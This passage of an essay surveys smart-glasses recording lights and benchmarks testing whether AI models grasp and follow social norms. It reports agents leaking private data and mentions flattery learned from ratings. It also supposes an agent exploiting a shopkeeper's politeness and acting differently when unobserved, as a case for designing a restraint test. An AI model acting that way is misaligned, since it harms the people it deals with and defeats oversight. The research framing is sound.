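Even a warning light that worked perfectly would only tell a passenger that a stranger is filming her, and she would still have to move, hide her face or ask him to stop. Wang and colleagues call this a trade-off between empowerment and burden, because giving bystanders a way to refuse also makes them responsible for defending themselves. Google's Juston Payne told CNN that an alert can be "weirdly disempowering" because it leaves people unsure what they are meant to do. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center added that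 a person may not feel safe confronting a stranger, and a worker may not want to confront a boss.

In the Chinese survey, 26% to 51% of people, depending on the setting, said they would ask the wearer to stop recording, and 52% to 80% said they would avoid the camera. Only 10% to 15% said they would accept being recorded in most settings, but 35% would in a work meeting. These are predictions, and the staged job interviews showed that people overestimate their courage in such situations. The higher acceptance in meetings fits Schroeder's point about bosses.

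The burden is a good reason not to rely on warnings alone, but they can still help. A woman who knows about the camera can at least turn away or stop talking about her divorce. The light may also deter a wearer who expects people to notice it, even if few do.

People may also stop noticing warnings that they see all the time. Meta gives this as its reason for keeping the light off during AI questions. If a wearer asked the AI 20 questions a day and filmed one video, and the light came on every time, only one signal in 21 would mean that the wearer was keeping a recording, and bystanders might learn to ignore them all. Keeping the light off for AI questions makes it a better sign that a video is being saved, but bystanders then get no sign that the camera is on in the other 20 cases.

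Meta's prediction is plausible, but its paper doesn't measure how quickly people get used to a recording light. Schroeder raised a related problem in EPIC's *Daily Beast* (2023) when she said that people see small lights and hear pings from other people's devices all the time. The number of lights will probably grow. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that yearly shipments of smart glasses without displays will roughly double between 2026 and 2030. A proper test would have to follow the same people for weeks, but the laptop experiment lasted an hour at most.

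### Testing whether AI models understand norms

Norm training is meant to teach machines to recognise a queue or a person who wants to be left alone, whereas warnings and notices leave people to adjust to the machines. Training could help where a machine lacks the social understanding that people rely on each other to have.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests that understanding with short videos filmed from one person's point of view. After each clip, the model chooses the most appropriate next action from five options, picks the best reason for it, and marks every option that would be sensible. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. The best answer is to get to dry ground first, rather than keep a safe distance or step straight in to help. The benchmark has 1,853 questions, and two people had to agree on each answer.

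The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video, its score fell to 22.1%, slightly worse than always choosing the same option. More than 70% of the models' errors came from poor reasoning about norms, and fewer than a quarter from misreading the scene. The models were particularly weak at making their intentions clear to others, which a driverless car also fails to do when nobody can tell why it has stopped. Companies have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the scores are out of date as a measure of AI's abilities.

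Results also depend heavily on the questions. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o was right about five norms 98.75% of the time from text and 92.5% of the time from images. The same model scored 39.8% on EgoNormia's videos. It could evidently recognize many rules but had trouble when several of them conflicted.

A model can also confuse what it sees people doing with what it ought to do. *EgoGapBench* (2026) added an option describing something that happened in the video to 543 EgoNormia questions. Models chose it often enough to lower their accuracy sharply, whereas an unrelated extra option had no such effect. A robot with this weakness might follow passengers hurrying through a gap when it should have let them go first.

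### Learning a norm that nobody explains

Everyday rules differ between places, so a robot will encounter some that were not in its training data. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether AI agents follow norms that are not in their instructions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invent the norms in *NormGym* so that no model can have learned them in training.

In NormGym, a newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or post office with five to nine other characters and has errands to do, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The place has one hidden rule, for instance that people must use a particular door or queue in a zigzag. Anyone who breaks the rule can still carry on, but a red X briefly appears on them. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, then must run errands in new situations without further learning. The shortest route always breaks the rule.

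The models tested included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have released newer models since. The best model tested finished its errands without breaking the rule in about 166 of 300 test runs (55.3%). The models sometimes corrected themselves after getting a red X, but they learned little from watching others behave well or get sanctioned. Further training improved this only slightly.

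Rules are easier to learn in the simulation than on a real street in one respect, because everyone who breaks the rule immediately gets an unmistakable mark. The littering experiment in Bern showed that people on a real street seldom object directly, so a robot that learns mainly from being reprimanded would have few reprimands to learn from. The simulation is harder in another respect, because its made-up rules have no purpose that a newcomer could guess, while a robot that knows why people queue can work out much of how to behave in a queue.

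### Tests of information sharing and navigation

Some tests are based on contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. A question might describe who wants to share what with whom and on what terms, then ask the model whether that is appropriate. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of cases in which people would not have.

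*PrivacyLens* (2024), by Yijia Shao and colleagues, is a stricter test because it has AI agents carry out tasks, such as writing a message, with access to information that includes private details. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when they only had to answer questions about what was appropriate. Both models are now old. Guangchen Lan and colleagues (2025) reduced such leaks in smaller models by training them on about 700 invented examples.

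Robots learn to move among people partly by imitation. For the dataset *SCAND* (2022), Haresh Karnan and colleagues recorded 8.7 hours of people steering robots considerately through public places by remote control. A program can learn from such recordings how close to pass and when to wait. Yu Fan Chen and colleagues (2017) instead trained a robot in simulation, rewarding it for reaching its goal and penalising it for collisions, for coming too close to others and for breaking customs such as passing on the right. The real robot could then move at walking pace among pedestrians.

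In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause showed that a robot that tries to avoid every place a pedestrian might go cannot find a safe path through a crowd, so it stops. Their solution was to plan the robot's path on the assumption that people will make room for it, as they do for each other. This works and is often reasonable, but it means the robot's plans rely on pedestrians' courtesy. Whether the robot also makes room for them depends on what its developers reward.

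Suppose waiting would delay a delivery robot by 4 seconds, while driving on would delay three pedestrians by 2 seconds each. A robot that counts only its own time drives on and saves 4 seconds. If it counts everyone's time equally, it waits, because driving on would delay the pedestrians by 6 seconds in total. This change in behaviour requires a different reward, not a better understanding of pavements. NormGym similarly measures the effect on others by counting the steps the other characters need to reach their goals.

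### Knowing a norm and declining to profit from it

A model that scores perfectly on EgoNormia might be better at exploiting people, because it would know when they are too polite to refuse. Companion apps already show some of this skill in their goodbye messages.

Li and colleagues partly separate knowing a norm from following it by telling one model the hidden rule and checking whether it then obeys. But obeying a rule doesn't show that a model would decline to profit from people's courtesy. In NormGym, the newcomer's reward is what it earns from its task, minus a fixed penalty each time the community sanctions it. Suppose a shortcut is worth 3 points and the penalty is 10. If a sanction is certain, taking the shortcut loses 7 points. If people object only one time in ten, the expected penalty is 1 point and the shortcut gains 2. When a machine exploits a courtesy, people usually step aside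 or keep talking without objecting, so an agent deterred only by sanctions would exploit every courtesy it could gain from.

A test of restraint would need situations in which a model can gain from someone's courtesy without breaking any visible rule. For example, an AI agent could phone a small shop to ask whether it stocks a certain lamp. After the shopkeeper politely answers, the agent could thank her and hang up, or keep her on the line with 20 more questions that are slightly useful to its owner. Researchers would separately ask the model whether it is fair to keep her talking, then count how many questions it asks her.

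Suppose the model says in 95 of 100 such calls that it ought to hang up after the first answer, but carries on in 38 of those 95. It would score 95% on knowledge of the norm but would have acted on that knowledge in only 57 of the 95 calls, or 60%. Researchers could also vary whether the shopkeeper has customers waiting, whether she can tell that the caller is a machine, and whether the agent has reason to think anyone will read the transcript. The last variation would test whether the model has only learned to avoid getting caught.

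The test would also need calls in which the shopkeeper is glad to chat, since otherwise a model could get full marks by hanging up on everyone. It should record the minutes she loses as well as the number of questions, because a developer would have to include those minutes in the agent's reward. As with the ratings that taught models to flatter, a reward that leaves them out would give the agent little reason to save her time.
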